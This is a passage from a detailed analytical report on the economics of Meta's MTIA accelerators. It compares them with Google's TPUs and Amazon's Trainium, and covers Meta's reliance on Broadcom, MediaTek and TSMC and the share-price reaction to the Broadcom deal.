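Nvidia has not shown that its GPUs beat MTIA on Meta's own work. Tan claims the opposite, that a chip designed for a customer's own language models will outperform any GPU at half the cost. He based this claim on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which Broadcom helped develop, and Millward reports that he compared the chip with Grace Blackwell, not the newer Vera Rubin. Nvidia and Broadcom both have a commercial interest in these comparisons. The only detailed measurements for MTIA are Meta's own, and they favor it for ranking.

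Nvidia also keeps improving its products. Suppose its next GPU does 50% more work per gigawatt and costs 20% more. A custom chip that matched the old GPU would then have an r of 0.67, and Meta's saving of $10 billion per gigawatt would become a loss of $2 billion. Meta responds by releasing a chip about every six months, which Song called "unusual for any silicon company" (Tech Brew, 2026). This reduces the risk of being stuck with an old design, but Meta has to pay for more designs and gets fewer chips of each. Reusing chiplets and racks keeps those costs down. TechInsights' *Server Architecture Trends* (2026) describes Meta's plan as a bet on this reuse and on stable workloads.

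### When the work changes

Betting that workloads will stay stable is reasonable for ranking but risky for generative AI. Meta acknowledged the problem in March, when it said AI models were "evolving faster than traditional chip development cycles", according to Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips*. Frequent releases also help, because if Meta misjudges demand with one design, another soon follows. But Meta still has to use the chips it has already bought.

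A wrong guess can be expensive, as Meta found with Nvidia's GB200 servers. Nvidia's standard design has two GPUs for each central processor. Meta ordered a version called Ariel with one GPU per processor, because ranking models need more ordinary processing and memory. Meta's language model teams then had to use the same machines. Ma and colleagues calculate that Ariel's total cost of ownership was 14% higher than the standard system's and say the decision cost Meta billions of dollars. Meta bought the standard version of the next generation.

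That was a fairly small change to a general-purpose product. A custom accelerator is harder to move to other work and has almost no resale value, because only Meta has the software for it. GPUs stay useful for a long time. According to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call, Nvidia said in late 2025 that customers were still fully using its Ampere chips, which date from 2020. If Meta could sell its GPUs for a tenth of their price after five years, the break-even point for custom chips would rise from 80% to 86%, ignoring the delay before it received the money. Meta's plan to sell computing to outsiders makes this difference more important, since most of those customers will want GPUs.

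Meta could argue that it doesn't need to resell aging MTIA chips because it has plenty of work for them, such as ranking posts for billions of people. Bloomberg quotes Li as saying that some of these workloads "really are very customized to us".

Idle chips would cost Meta more. If MTIA chips match GPUs when running but spend a quarter less time in use, r falls to 0.75 and Meta loses $2.5 billion per gigawatt. This could happen if software is late, a data center is not ready, or a model's developers prefer GPUs. Meta has a strong reason to keep every chip busy while computing is scarce, so the risk of idle chips is greatest in the first months of each new generation and after the shortage ends.

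## How do Google and Amazon do it, and is Broadcom their main partner?

Broadcom is the main design partner for Google's TPU and Meta's MTIA, but Amazon develops Trainium with other companies. Google has started to divide its TPU work among suppliers, and MediaTek now supplies one of its two newest chips. Google and Amazon have an advantage over Meta because both rent their accelerators to outside customers.

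### Google's TPU

In 2013, engineers at Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech recognition models of the time would double the computing that Google's data centers had to do. Google therefore decided to build a chip, and by 2015 it was running the first TPU in those data centers.

That chip could only do inference. Its core was a 256-by-256 grid of small multipliers. The chip first loaded part of the model into the grid, one parameter per multiplier. Input numbers then moved across the grid in step. Each multiplier multiplied the number that reached it by its stored parameter, added the result to a running sum and passed the sum to its neighbor, until the finished sums came out at the edge. The chip read each input once and used it many times, which saved most of the memory traffic. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that the chip ran their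 models 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and GPUs of its day. Later TPUs and Trainium use similar grids.

The second-generation TPU, introduced in 2017, could also train models, and Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018. The seventh generation, Ironwood, became generally available to cloud customers in November 2025. Google then split the eighth generation by task, unveiling the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference in April 2026, according to *Google rolls out its latest custom AI chips* (Nusca, 2026).

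The 8i targets a delay that affects every large language model, the wait for data from external memory. As a model writes an answer, it keeps its working data on the text so far in the KV cache, which it reads for each new token. SiliconANGLE's *Marvell shares jump 9.8% on Google chip design deal* (2026) reports that the 8i can hold the whole cache on the chip, which avoids that wait. Tan, whose company Broadcom sells the chip, told investors in September that the 8i matches or beats Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to StatementDog, but he gave no measurements.

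Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most important outside user of Google's TPUs. In October 2025 it agreed with Google to use up to a million of them. By September 2026 Broadcom was delivering Ironwood TPUs in high volume to Google and Anthropic, and Tan expected Anthropic to install one gigawatt of them during the year.

In late 2025, Google was also promoting TPUs for installation in customers' own data centers. Google Cloud executives thought wider adoption could capture up to 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue, according to press reports cited by TrendForce. Ten percent would have been over $20 billion a year at the time, and about $46 billion at Nvidia's late-2026 rate. Meta, which is also trying to build its own chips, was one of the possible buyers.

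### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon got its chip team by buying Annapurna Labs, an Israeli startup, for a reported $350 million in 2015. Annapurna's engineers first designed chips that handle networking and storage for Amazon's servers, then a general-purpose processor called Graviton. Their first AI chip, Inferentia, reached cloud customers in 2019, and Amazon announced Trainium a year later.

Amazon released Trainium3 in December 2025 and said it was already working on a fourth generation. Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory that supplies 4.9 terabytes a second, and Amazon connects up to 144 of the chips into one system. Meta's MTIA 400 has nearly twice the memory bandwidth, but Amazon had installed more than 1.4 million of the older Trainium2 chips by February 2026, while Meta's comparable chips were still in the laboratory. At 500 watts each, those chips draw 0.7 gigawatts,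 or about 1.4 gigawatts with the rest of the data center.

Anthropic is also the largest outside user of Amazon's chips. The New Carlisle site in Indiana is part of a project Amazon built for Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to take up to five gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium-based capacity over the following years. OpenAI had agreed in February to use about two gigawatts.

These very large orders are weaker evidence of Trainium's quality than they seem, because Amazon has invested billions of dollars in both customers. Google also owns part of Anthropic. A supplier that funds its customers can influence which chips they choose. But Anthropic also uses Nvidia GPUs and can compare all three kinds of chip on the same models, and it would be expensive to run several gigawatts of chips that performed badly just to please an investor.

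Amazon says Trainium2 offers 30–40% better price-performance than its Nvidia-based cloud servers. Amazon sets the rental prices for both, so the gap partly reflects its pricing. It could produce the same gap by accepting a thinner profit on Trainium to win users.

### What outside customers are worth

Renting out chips helps Google and Amazon pay for design by spreading the fixed costs over more chips. In the savings estimate for Meta, $3 billion of fixed costs spread over three gigawatts added $1 billion per gigawatt. The same $3 billion would add less than $0.2 billion per gigawatt if spread over the 16 gigawatts of TPUs that Broadcom expects to deliver for Anthropic by the end of 2028. Google probably spends more on design than Meta, but it would have to spend over five times as much to lose this advantage.

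Outside customers also pay a markup over cost. Meta uses MTIA only internally, so it can recover its costs only by spending less on other companies' chips or earning more from its own apps.

Without outside customers for its chips, Meta can change its software whenever it likes, while Google and Amazon have to write documentation, support other companies' code and keep old chips available. This may be a fair trade for ranking, where Meta's own demand is enormous. It is a worse one for generative AI, where demand is hard to predict and outside customers would give Meta a second use for its chips.

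IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* argues that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had each closed the gap with Google in custom chips, power and models by mid-2026. This seems too generous to Meta's chips, since Broadcom expects three gigawatts of MTIA through 2028, less than a fifth of what it expects for a single TPU user outside Google.

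### Who designs what

In *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*, Wheatley (2026) names Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies whose accelerators Broadcom helps design, but does not name Amazon. The belief that Broadcom is the main partner of Meta, Google and Amazon may come from a quick reading of the news. Reporting on the Meta deal in April, Babu wrote that all three were designing their own chips, and in the next paragraph called Broadcom "one of the biggest winners of generative AI". Both statements are true, but Broadcom can profit from the boom without working on every chip.

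| Chip | Owner's part | Outside design partners | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Architecture and software | Broadcom for Ironwood and TPU 8i, MediaTek for TPU 8t | Broadcom has named all three chips, but MediaTek does not name its customer |
| Amazon Trainium | Chip design by Annapurna Labs, and software | Marvell and Alchip | Marvell has announced its agreement, while Alchip's part rests mainly on analysts' accounts |
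| Meta MTIA | Architecture and software | Broadcom, with MediaTek and others reported for future work | Meta and Broadcom announced their partnership jointly |

Amazon does more of the design in-house than Google or Meta, and hires outside firms for the physical layout and for managing production. Marvell, a US chip company, announced a five-year agreement with Amazon in December 2024 that covers custom AI products and networking parts. A year later, an analyst at the brokerage Benchmark concluded that Marvell had lost the work on Amazon's Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips to Alchip, a smaller Taiwanese design firm. Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, denied losing the business. Outsiders still can't tell how the two firms divide the work, but in both accounts it goes to them rather than to Broadcom.

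Broadcom may still sell Amazon other equipment. Charlie Kawwas, who runs its semiconductor business, said in September that even large AI companies that do not use Broadcom's accelerators use its Tomahawk 6 network switch. He did not name them. If Amazon is one of them, Broadcom supplies the network around Trainium, a different role from helping to design the chip.

MediaTek is similarly discreet about Google. Futurum Group's *MediaTek Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Driven by AI ASIC Ramp Visibility* quotes MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, who referred in the spring to a project for "a US Hyperscale customer", meaning one of the largest data center operators. The clearest company statement comes from MediaTek's competitor, Broadcom. Tan said in September that Broadcom was shipping the TPU 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t, even though work on the 8t had started earlier.

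His account also confirms that the training chip is MediaTek's and the inference chip is Broadcom's. Mujtaba's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* had reported the reverse shortly before Google unveiled them.

### The Google agreement of April 2026

Eight days before the Meta announcement, Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement with Google. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing for investors, describes two contracts. Under the first, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of Google's TPUs. Under the second, it will supply networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031".

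Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) applied the 2031 date to both the chips and the components. In the filing, the date appears next to the components contract, and the words "up to" suggest that even this contract could end sooner. The TPU contract may also run until 2031, but the wording is unclear. The filing gives no quantities and does not describe Broadcom as Google's only supplier. Reuters noted that the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

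In September, Tan said Broadcom planned to deliver "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs a year under the agreement for the next several years. That is much larger than Broadcom's business with Meta, though Meta's agreement at least includes a firm commitment for the first gigawatt.

According to the same filing, Anthropic will get access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom, starting in 2027. Anthropic's use of that capacity depends on its "continued commercial success". Five months later, Tan expected five gigawatts for Anthropic in 2027 alone. Anthropic has since gone public, which should make the chips easier to pay for.

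### Broadcom's six customers

Broadcom has six customers for custom accelerators. Tan named four of them in September and said those four would be huge. He did not identify the other two, and neither Amazon nor Broadcom has said that Amazon is one of them.

| Customer | Chip | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | TPU | 1 GW | 5 GW | Another 10 GW |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño and its successor | Shipping, no figure | 1.3 GW | Over 5 GW |
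| Meta | Three generations of MTIA | No separate figure | No separate figure | 3 GW in total by the end of the year |
| Google | TPU | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Two unnamed | Not disclosed | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Meta's three gigawatts are about a tenth of the roughly 30 that Broadcom's customers have planned for fiscal 2027 and 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI account for over 21 gigawatts, or about 70%. Tan expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest accelerator customer in 2027 and 2028, with OpenAI second in 2028. Google buys tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year, so Meta is probably the smallest of the four named customers.

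Meta is also one of Broadcom's safest customers. Tan said four of the six customers could pay for their own hardware, and that Broadcom had set up a financing scheme for the other two, Anthropic and OpenAI, with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The scheme is meant to fund more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Broadcom guarantees part of the hardware's future value but takes no comparable risk for Meta. An analyst on the call put Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first gigawatt at about $29 billion. Thuener confirmed the figure but considers the risk low.

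Anthropic's orders are less independent of Google than they appear in the table. The chips are TPUs, so about 16 of the 25 gigawatts in the table are for Google's design. If Google gave a whole TPU generation to another design partner, Broadcom could lose some of Anthropic's business along with Google's.

Custom accelerators made up 73% of Broadcom's $16.7 billion in AI revenue in the quarter that ended in August, or about $12.2 billion. Broadcom raised its forecast of AI revenue for fiscal 2026, which ended around the start of November, from $56 billion to $58 billion. It expects about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. Tan expects networking to grow as fast as accelerators, so if accelerators keep their 73% share, they would bring in about $84 billion in fiscal 2027 and $168 billion in fiscal 2028.

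Broadcom's revenue targets are hard to reconcile with its customers' planned gigawatts. Late in the September call, Tan said Broadcom's sales were worth $20–30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $345 billion it expects over the two years would cover 12 to 17 gigawatts, about half of what its customers have planned. Yet he had earlier welcomed Rasgon's figure of $11–12 billion per gigawatt, which assumes that all 30 gigawatts are shipped. If the higher price is right, far fewer than 30 will go into production in time, and Meta's three gigawatts could be among those delayed. The revenue targets look more reliable than the gigawatt plans, since Tan said Broadcom had already secured the supplies to meet them.

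### Is Google moving work to MediaTek?

Reports that Google wants to leave Broadcom go back to at least 2023. That year, *To Reduce AI Costs, Google Wants to Ditch Broadcom*, by Ma, Gardizy and Victor, reported that Google executives had extensively discussed dropping Broadcom as early as 2027. Google said then that it saw no change in the relationship. As 2027 approached, it signed a new long-term agreement with Broadcom.

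In the meantime, Google brought in a second supplier, MediaTek. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) attributes the move to cost. Broadcom works on a turnkey basis, buying what the chip needs and selling Google a finished product. With MediaTek, Google divides the job into parts and aims to avoid a markup of 15–20%. That markup would make up $1.3–1.7 billion of $10 billion in purchases. It most likely applies to parts such as memory that Broadcom buys from others and passes on. It can't be Broadcom's whole profit, because the company's semiconductor business has a gross margin of about 67%.

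MediaTek began shipping its first AI accelerator in September and expects it to bring in $2.5 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and about $16 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026). In the spring it had expected $2 billion for the quarter. At the new forecast, this one chip for one customer would bring in nearly half as much in the fourth quarter as all of MediaTek's products did in the third, when revenue was NT$168 billion, according to TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026).

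MediaTek says $16 billion would be roughly 20% of the market for custom AI accelerators, which implies a market of about $80 billion. Broadcom expects slightly more than that from its own accelerator sales in fiscal 2027. If Broadcom's target is right and the two companies are counting the same things, MediaTek's share would be at most 16%, and Broadcom would sell about five times as much as MediaTek.

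The most specific evidence of a shift came on 20 November 2026 from Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities who surveys Asian chip suppliers. Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026) reports Kuo's finding that Google had cut its 2027 plans for the Broadcom-designed 8i family by about a million chips, or roughly 20%. Most of the chips cut were the more expensive 8i Max. Kuo also expected Google to take more of MediaTek's 8t, though the details were not final. He linked the change to Google's repeated statements that research on its most advanced models gets computing power first.

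That explanation has little to do with Broadcom's prices or the quality of its work. If Google wants to do more training and has a limited supply of parts and data center space, it will order more of the 8t, its training chip, regardless of who designed it. It could reverse the change in another year. The report is one analyst's reading of the supply chain, and it is unclear from the report whether the cut affects the TPUs that Anthropic gets through Broadcom or only those for Google itself.

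S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expect MediaTek's AI chips to bring in NT$1.4 trillion (over $40 billion) in 2028. Dividing that by the nearly five million chips Counterpoint Research forecasts for that year gives about $9,000 each. Broadcom's finished chips probably cost more, so by this crude estimate, losing sales of a million chips would cost it at least $9 billion, or 8% of its fiscal 2027 target. Broadcom might make up much of that elsewhere, since Tan said demand exceeded the target and customers wanted more than it could supply.

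Broadcom published its targets on 2 September, well before Kuo's report, so they are not a response to it. The company is next due to report results on 9 December. On the September call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Google was not taking more chips when it kept saying it was short of supply. Tan replied at length about Anthropic and OpenAI but did not explain Google's orders. Earlier in the call, he had said that the partnership with Google had never been stronger.

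In October, MediaTek executives responded to rumors that the company's second accelerator was delayed and that packaging was producing too many faulty units. They said the chip was on track for mass production in the first quarter of 2028, according to Liu (2026), in *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028*. In the spring, TrendForce had relayed a Taiwanese report that gave the date as the end of 2027. The two dates are only months apart, but a delay in a MediaTek chip would give Google a reason to keep ordering from Broadcom.

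Google is spreading its later work even more widely. In June, Kuo reported that Google had chosen MediaTek as the only development partner for Triggerfish, an upgraded ninth-generation TPU with more memory, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL stock dips premarket after breakout week*. In August, Marvell disclosed that it would design chips for Google "that attach to the TPU ecosystem", including inference chips and network controllers.

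Marvell also gave Google the right to buy about 59 million of its shares at $206.58 each, in stages through Marvell's fiscal 2033. SiliconANGLE's figure of $12.2 billion is what Google would pay for all the shares. At that day's closing price of $237, they were worth about $1.8 billion more than that. AMD gave Meta a similar incentive, so suppliers now seem willing to give up part of their future gains to win this kind of customer.

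Broadcom could lose share at Google and still sell it more chips. Fubon Research, a Taiwanese brokerage's research arm, estimates that Google plans to have 12–15 million TPUs made in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*. Even if all of MediaTek's nearly five million chips that year were TPUs, that would leave seven to ten million for Broadcom and any other partners. On Kuo's figures, Google's 2027 plan for the 8i family is about four million after the cut.

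## Does Meta exchange one dependence for another?

To some extent it does. MTIA makes Meta less exposed to Nvidia's prices and decisions, but Meta now relies on Broadcom for work that could take two years to move elsewhere. Meta's own chips also give it little protection against shortages of manufacturing capacity or memory, because TSMC makes the processors for both Nvidia and MTIA, and both need the same scarce memory.

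### What Broadcom supplies

According to Tom's Hardware, Meta's chips will use a Broadcom platform that combines a customer's own circuits with standard ones for logic, memory, and moving data on and off the chip.

Moving data off a chip is difficult. Data travels along thousands of parallel wires inside the chip, but the package has room for far fewer outside connections. A circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) therefore merges many slow streams into one fast stream, and a matching circuit at the other end separates them again. The fastest SerDes circuits carry about 200 billion bits a second over a single link. At that speed the signal arrives badly distorted, so the receiver has to work out the original bits. Broadcom has spent decades refining these circuits for its network switches.

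Broadcom also helps with the chip's physical layout. MTIA 200 runs at 1.35 gigahertz, according to Rijo, so a signal has about 0.74 billionths of a second to get through each stage of a circuit. Engineers have to place billions of transistors so that every signal arrives in time and no part of the chip overheats.

Packaging gets harder with each MTIA generation. MTIA 500 combines four computing chiplets, two networking chiplets, one chiplet that connects to the server's main processor, and several stacks of HBM. These pieces expand by different amounts as they warm up, and one bad joint can ruin the whole unit, including its expensive memory.

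Someone also has to reserve production at TSMC, order parts, arrange tests and find out why chips fail. Meta makes manufacturing easier by building spare processing elements into the grid, so it can still use a chip with a few faulty ones.

Broadcom makes Ethernet switches, and it also makes lasers for optical links in its own factories. Millward reports that customers use Broadcom's newer Tomahawk switches with both GPUs and custom accelerators, so Meta might depend on Broadcom for networking even if it bought only GPUs. However, IEEE ComSoc's *Meta's Iris AI chip for MTIA* (2026) notes that Meta gets fiber-optic equipment from Sumitomo Electric of Japan, so Broadcom is not its only optical supplier.

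### What Meta could take elsewhere

The companies have not published a full list of who designs which part of MTIA, so some of this table is inference.

| Part | Main provider | What a move would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grid | Meta, with some processor cores from Andes Technology | Meta can take its own design to another partner |
| Software | Meta | Changes where the new chip behaves differently |
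| SerDes and similar circuits | Probably Broadcom | Replacement circuits from another company |
| Physical layout | Broadcom and Meta | Another team has to redo most of it |
| Package design | Broadcom, with the packaging company | A new design and new reliability tests |
| Manufacturing management | Broadcom | Meta could use its own staff, including people from Rivos |
| Switches and optics | Broadcom and others | Another supplier's equipment, tested with Meta's network |

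Meta also depends to a small degree on Andes, whose cores handle scheduling. They use RISC-V, an open instruction set that any company may build on, so Meta could replace Andes's cores with another firm's or design its own, which was Rivos's specialty.

### The cost of leaving Broadcom

Meta could take the compute grid from a finished MTIA design to MediaTek, but it probably has no right to take Broadcom's SerDes circuits. MediaTek would have to provide its own. These would differ in size, power use and the position of their connections, so engineers would have to rearrange the chip around them and recheck all the timing.

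TSMC would then need new masks, the patterned plates it uses to print circuits onto silicon. A full set for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars, and each type of chiplet needs its own set. The first samples would arrive at least three months later, and Meta would have to test them. MTIA 200 took just under nine months to go from first samples to production in 16 data center regions, according to Rijo. If Meta found a serious fault, it would need corrected masks and would have to wait for TSMC to make new samples.

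The direct costs are manageable. Three sets of masks at $30 million each would cost $90 million, and 300 engineers at $500,000 a year would cost $225 million over 18 months. But if the move delayed one gigawatt of MTIA chips and Meta bought GPUs instead, it would pay about $35 billion for hardware rather than $25 billion. The extra $10 billion is about 30 times the direct costs, assuming MTIA does as much work per gigawatt as the GPUs.

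Broadcom therefore has considerable power over the price of a chip it helped design. On the same figures, it could charge up to 40% more before GPUs became just as cheap. If MTIA did only 80% as much work, it would cost Meta the same as GPUs once buildings and power are included, and any price increase would make GPUs the better choice. So Broadcom has the most pricing power when MTIA performs well. The contract may fix the price of the first gigawatt, but Meta still has to order the later ones.

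Meta can avoid most of the delay by changing partners between chip generations. Meta takes about two years to develop a chip and plans to release one every six months, so it has roughly four generations in development at once. It could give the newest generation to another firm and leave the others with Broadcom, much as Google divided its latest TPUs between Broadcom and MediaTek. Tan advises Meta on its chip roadmap, so he would probably learn of such a plan early.

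### How shared racks help

MTIA 400, 450 and 500 use the same racks, which would make it cheaper for Meta to change partners. If another firm's version of the chip fitted within the same space and power limits, Meta would not need to redesign the cooling, power supplies or cabling.

Chiplets could reduce the cost further, and Meta says it can make different chiplets on different manufacturing processes. If it gave the computing chiplet to a new partner and kept the networking chiplets, it would need one new set of masks instead of three. But the new chiplet would have to connect to the old ones, and Broadcom might not want to help a competitor do that.

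Shared racks also help Broadcom keep its networking business, because any new chip has to work with the switches already in them. Open standards limit this advantage, since other companies sell Ethernet switches and Meta's racks follow the Open Compute Project, a set of hardware standards that many manufacturers use. Broadcom also takes part in an agreement led by Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI on common specifications for optical links between chips, which should make it easier to buy these links from several suppliers.

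### Bottlenecks that Nvidia and MTIA share

TSMC made Meta's MTIA 100 on a seven-nanometer process and its MTIA 200 on a five-nanometer one. TSMC also makes Nvidia's and AMD's main AI processors, so Meta cannot avoid relying on it by splitting orders among MTIA, Nvidia and AMD chips. Interactive Brokers describes custom chips as a "second supply chain" but adds that Meta's reliance on Broadcom and TSMC keeps advanced manufacturing concentrated.

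TSMC also does much of the industry's advanced packaging. Intel offers an alternative called EMIB, which connects neighboring chips through small silicon bridges in the board beneath them. In October, MediaTek's executives had to answer questions about how many usable units this process was producing, according to Liu, so investors were not yet convinced that it worked well enough.

Memory is a newer problem for MTIA. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would delay the later chips but not the MTIA 200. The MTIA 300 has 216 gigabytes of HBM, somewhat more than Nvidia's B200. Meta became somewhat more dependent on HBM makers in order to get chips that can run language models.

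Broadcom said in September that it had secured enough supply to meet its AI revenue targets through fiscal 2028, but not enough to meet all the demand above those targets. One constraint was substrates, the small boards that connect a chip package to the rest of the server. Broadcom expects a facility in Singapore to ease that shortage somewhat in fiscal 2027.

Broadcom can secure parts for its own products, but Tan warned that memory shortages and unfinished data center buildings could still delay customers' deployment. Millward also reports that Broadcom does not supply memory to customers, which seems inconsistent with its buying what Google's chips need. The remark may refer to ordinary server memory rather than HBM. If it includes HBM, Meta has to compete with Nvidia to secure its own.

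Broadcom also has to divide the supply it has secured among all its customers. In a shortage, Meta would be one of Broadcom's smaller customers, with about a tenth of the planned gigawatts, whereas it is one of Nvidia's largest. Meta may have a contractual right to the first gigawatt, but it has less claim on chips it has not yet ordered.

### A price rise and a factory stoppage

In this example, Meta needs seven gigawatts of new hardware in a year. It can buy all of it from Nvidia at $35 billion per gigawatt, or buy five gigawatts from Nvidia and two gigawatts of MTIA chips. The MTIA chips do the same work per gigawatt, and both suppliers deliver evenly through the year.

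| Event | All 7 GW from Nvidia | 5 GW from Nvidia and 2 GW of MTIA | Benefit of MTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia raises prices by 20% | Meta pays $49 billion more | Meta pays $35 billion more | $14 billion |
| TSMC produces nothing for three months | Meta loses 1.75 GW | Meta loses 1.75 GW | None |

MTIA softens the price rise only for the two gigawatts that Meta has already ordered. To avoid more of the increase, Meta would need additional MTIA chips, which take months to make even if TSMC has capacity. Broadcom might also take the opportunity to raise its prices on later orders.

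The stoppage removes a quarter of the year's deliveries in both cases. The real loss could be larger, because a power cut or an earthquake can ruin chips that are partway through production. When the factories restarted, every customer would want to be first to receive its missing chips.

A smaller problem at TSMC might affect only one kind of chip. Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs use a three-nanometer process, while Broadcom says the new MTIA chips will use a two-nanometer one. If TSMC had trouble only with the two-nanometer process, Meta could still receive the GPUs it continues to buy from Nvidia.

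### Alternatives to Broadcom

Meta has several other chip partners, but most of its confirmed arrangements do not replace what Broadcom does for MTIA.

| Company | Work for Meta | Evidence | Could it replace Broadcom on MTIA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivos | Chip designers and processor technology | Confirmed purchase | Partly, especially in managing manufacturing |
| Arm | Central processors | Confirmed agreement | Not with this work |
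| Qualcomm | Central processors, in production from the second half of 2028 | Confirmed agreement | Not with this work |
| MediaTek | AI accelerators | Supply-chain reports | Yes, if the reports are right |

In June, Qualcomm (2026) announced an agreement with Meta covering several generations of central processors, starting with the Dragonfly C1000. Qualcomm can therefore be an important partner for Meta without working on MTIA, though it could take on more. The data center plans that Qualcomm (2026) published the same day include custom chips and its own AI300 accelerator, and in September Qualcomm (2026) announced that it would work with Amazon on customized silicon and optical connections. Qualcomm thus competes for the kind of work Broadcom does, but these announcements don't show that Meta has asked it to design an accelerator.

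The evidence on MediaTek is more relevant but less certain. 赵's *报道：联发科ASIC拿下谷歌以外“第二大客户”，预计为Meta* relays a report by the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES that MediaTek was working with Meta, mainly on AI accelerators. According to the report, the project had continued despite Meta's deals with Broadcom, Arm and Qualcomm, and people in the industry expected Meta to become MediaTek's second large customer for custom AI chips, after Google.

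MediaTek has since confirmed part of this. According to Liu, its executives said in October that a second customer would bring in revenue from 2028. Morningstar's *2454*, a company analysis from November, also treats the second customer as confirmed and adds that MediaTek is expanding into complete racks. MediaTek does not appear to have named the customer. Meta would fit, but so would another large cloud company. If it is Meta, MediaTek's chips would start to arrive while Broadcom is still delivering its three gigawatts, and Meta could compare the two before placing later orders.

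Moving to MediaTek would not end Meta's reliance on TSMC. Rick Tsai, MediaTek's chief executive, called TSMC "our most important partner", according to Reuters' *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’* (2026). MediaTek also has financial ties to Nvidia, which bought $3.5 billion of the $3.9 billion in convertible bonds that MediaTek issued in August. If Nvidia exchanged its bonds for shares at MediaTek's market value of about $200 billion, it would own less than 2% of the company, too little to control MediaTek's work for Meta.

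Using many partners also has drawbacks. 赵 reports that chip designers told DIGITIMES that Meta's AI chip strategy looked scattered and that the company had changed its plans several times. Each extra partner means another team to coordinate and another set of design costs, spread over fewer chips.

The Rivos engineers could eventually take over some of Broadcom's work, but Meta would still need SerDes circuits and access to TSMC. The team may be most useful in negotiations, because it helps Meta judge what Broadcom's work should cost.

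### When two suppliers are better than one

Meta can benefit from having Broadcom as a supplier even if Broadcom isn't ideal. Nvidia and Broadcom are both hard to replace, but they make separate decisions about prices, product schedules and which customers to serve first. If one treats Meta badly, Meta can give more of its next order to the other.

Having a second supplier helps most when one supplier's design fails. If each supplier has a 10% chance of being seriously late in a given year, and the delays are independent, a company with one supplier has a 10% chance of getting nothing on time. With two suppliers, the chance that both are late falls to 1%, although the chance that at least one is late rises to 19%. Meta would have problems more often, but they would usually affect only part of its order.

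If there is also a 2% chance that TSMC, which both suppliers use, stops production and delays everyone, the chance of getting nothing on time is about 12% with one supplier and 3% with two. Two suppliers are still much safer, but TSMC accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining risk, and adding a third designer that also uses TSMC would barely reduce it.

In 2022, Meta scrapped an earlier in-house chip that had missed internal targets and ordered Nvidia GPUs instead, according to Rijo. It also had to redesign several data centers for the GPUs. Meta now runs many production models on both GPUs and MTIA, so a similar failure should be less disruptive if it can get enough GPUs.

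To protect itself against a stoppage at TSMC, Meta would need chips from another foundry, such as Samsung or Intel. Each foundry has its own rules for laying out transistors and wires, so Meta could not reuse the MTIA design files as they are. Before the stoppage, it would have to redo much of the physical design, replace the SerDes circuits and pay for new masks.

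## What did the rise in Broadcom's shares show?

Investors thought the Meta agreement was good for Broadcom. The company's shares gained 4.2% in the first full session after the announcement, about three percentage points more than the wider market explains. The rise is much weaker evidence of the deal's value to Meta. Broadcom's shares were below their pre-announcement price by the end of June and 14% below it by the end of November.

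### From the announcement to the next close

Broadcom's shares closed at $380.78 on 14 April, before the news. Regular trading in New York ends at 4 p.m., but investors can trade electronically until 8 p.m. That evening, journalists and websites published several different figures for Broadcom's gain.

| Reading | Price | Gain over $380.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground News' *Broadcom and Meta Forge Multiyear Chip Partnership to Power AI Infrastructure* | $392.26 | 3.0% |
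| Malik (2026), in *Why Did AVGO Stock Jump Over 3% In After-Hours Trading Today?* | about $393.00 | 3.2% |
| Parameter | $393.50 | 3.3% |
| Babu, for Reuters | about $394.10 | 3.5% |
| Opening price, 15 April | $389.88 | 2.4% |
| Closing price, 15 April | $396.72 | 4.2% |

The evening gains are all measured from the same close, so they differ only because each writer checked the price at a different time. The highest and lowest are less than $2 a share apart, and a handful of orders can move the price that much in extended trading, when there are few buyers and sellers. Malik published at 9:54 p.m., almost two hours after trading stopped, so 3.2% is probably close to the final gain for the evening.

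Another reported gain, 3.4%, would require a share price of $393.73. Parameter reported the closest price, but it gives a gain of 3.34%, which rounds to 3.3%. The 3.4% figure therefore either comes from a different minute or was rounded carelessly.

The gain had shrunk to 2.4% by the next morning's opening, then grew through the day. About 29.6 million Broadcom shares were traded, 16% more than the average of the previous 20 sessions, according to Stock Alarm's *historical prices*. The table compares Broadcom's close with those of Meta, Nvidia, AMD and an equal-weighted index of large US-listed chip companies.

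| | Close, 14 April | Close, 15 April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $380.78 | $396.72 | +4.2% |
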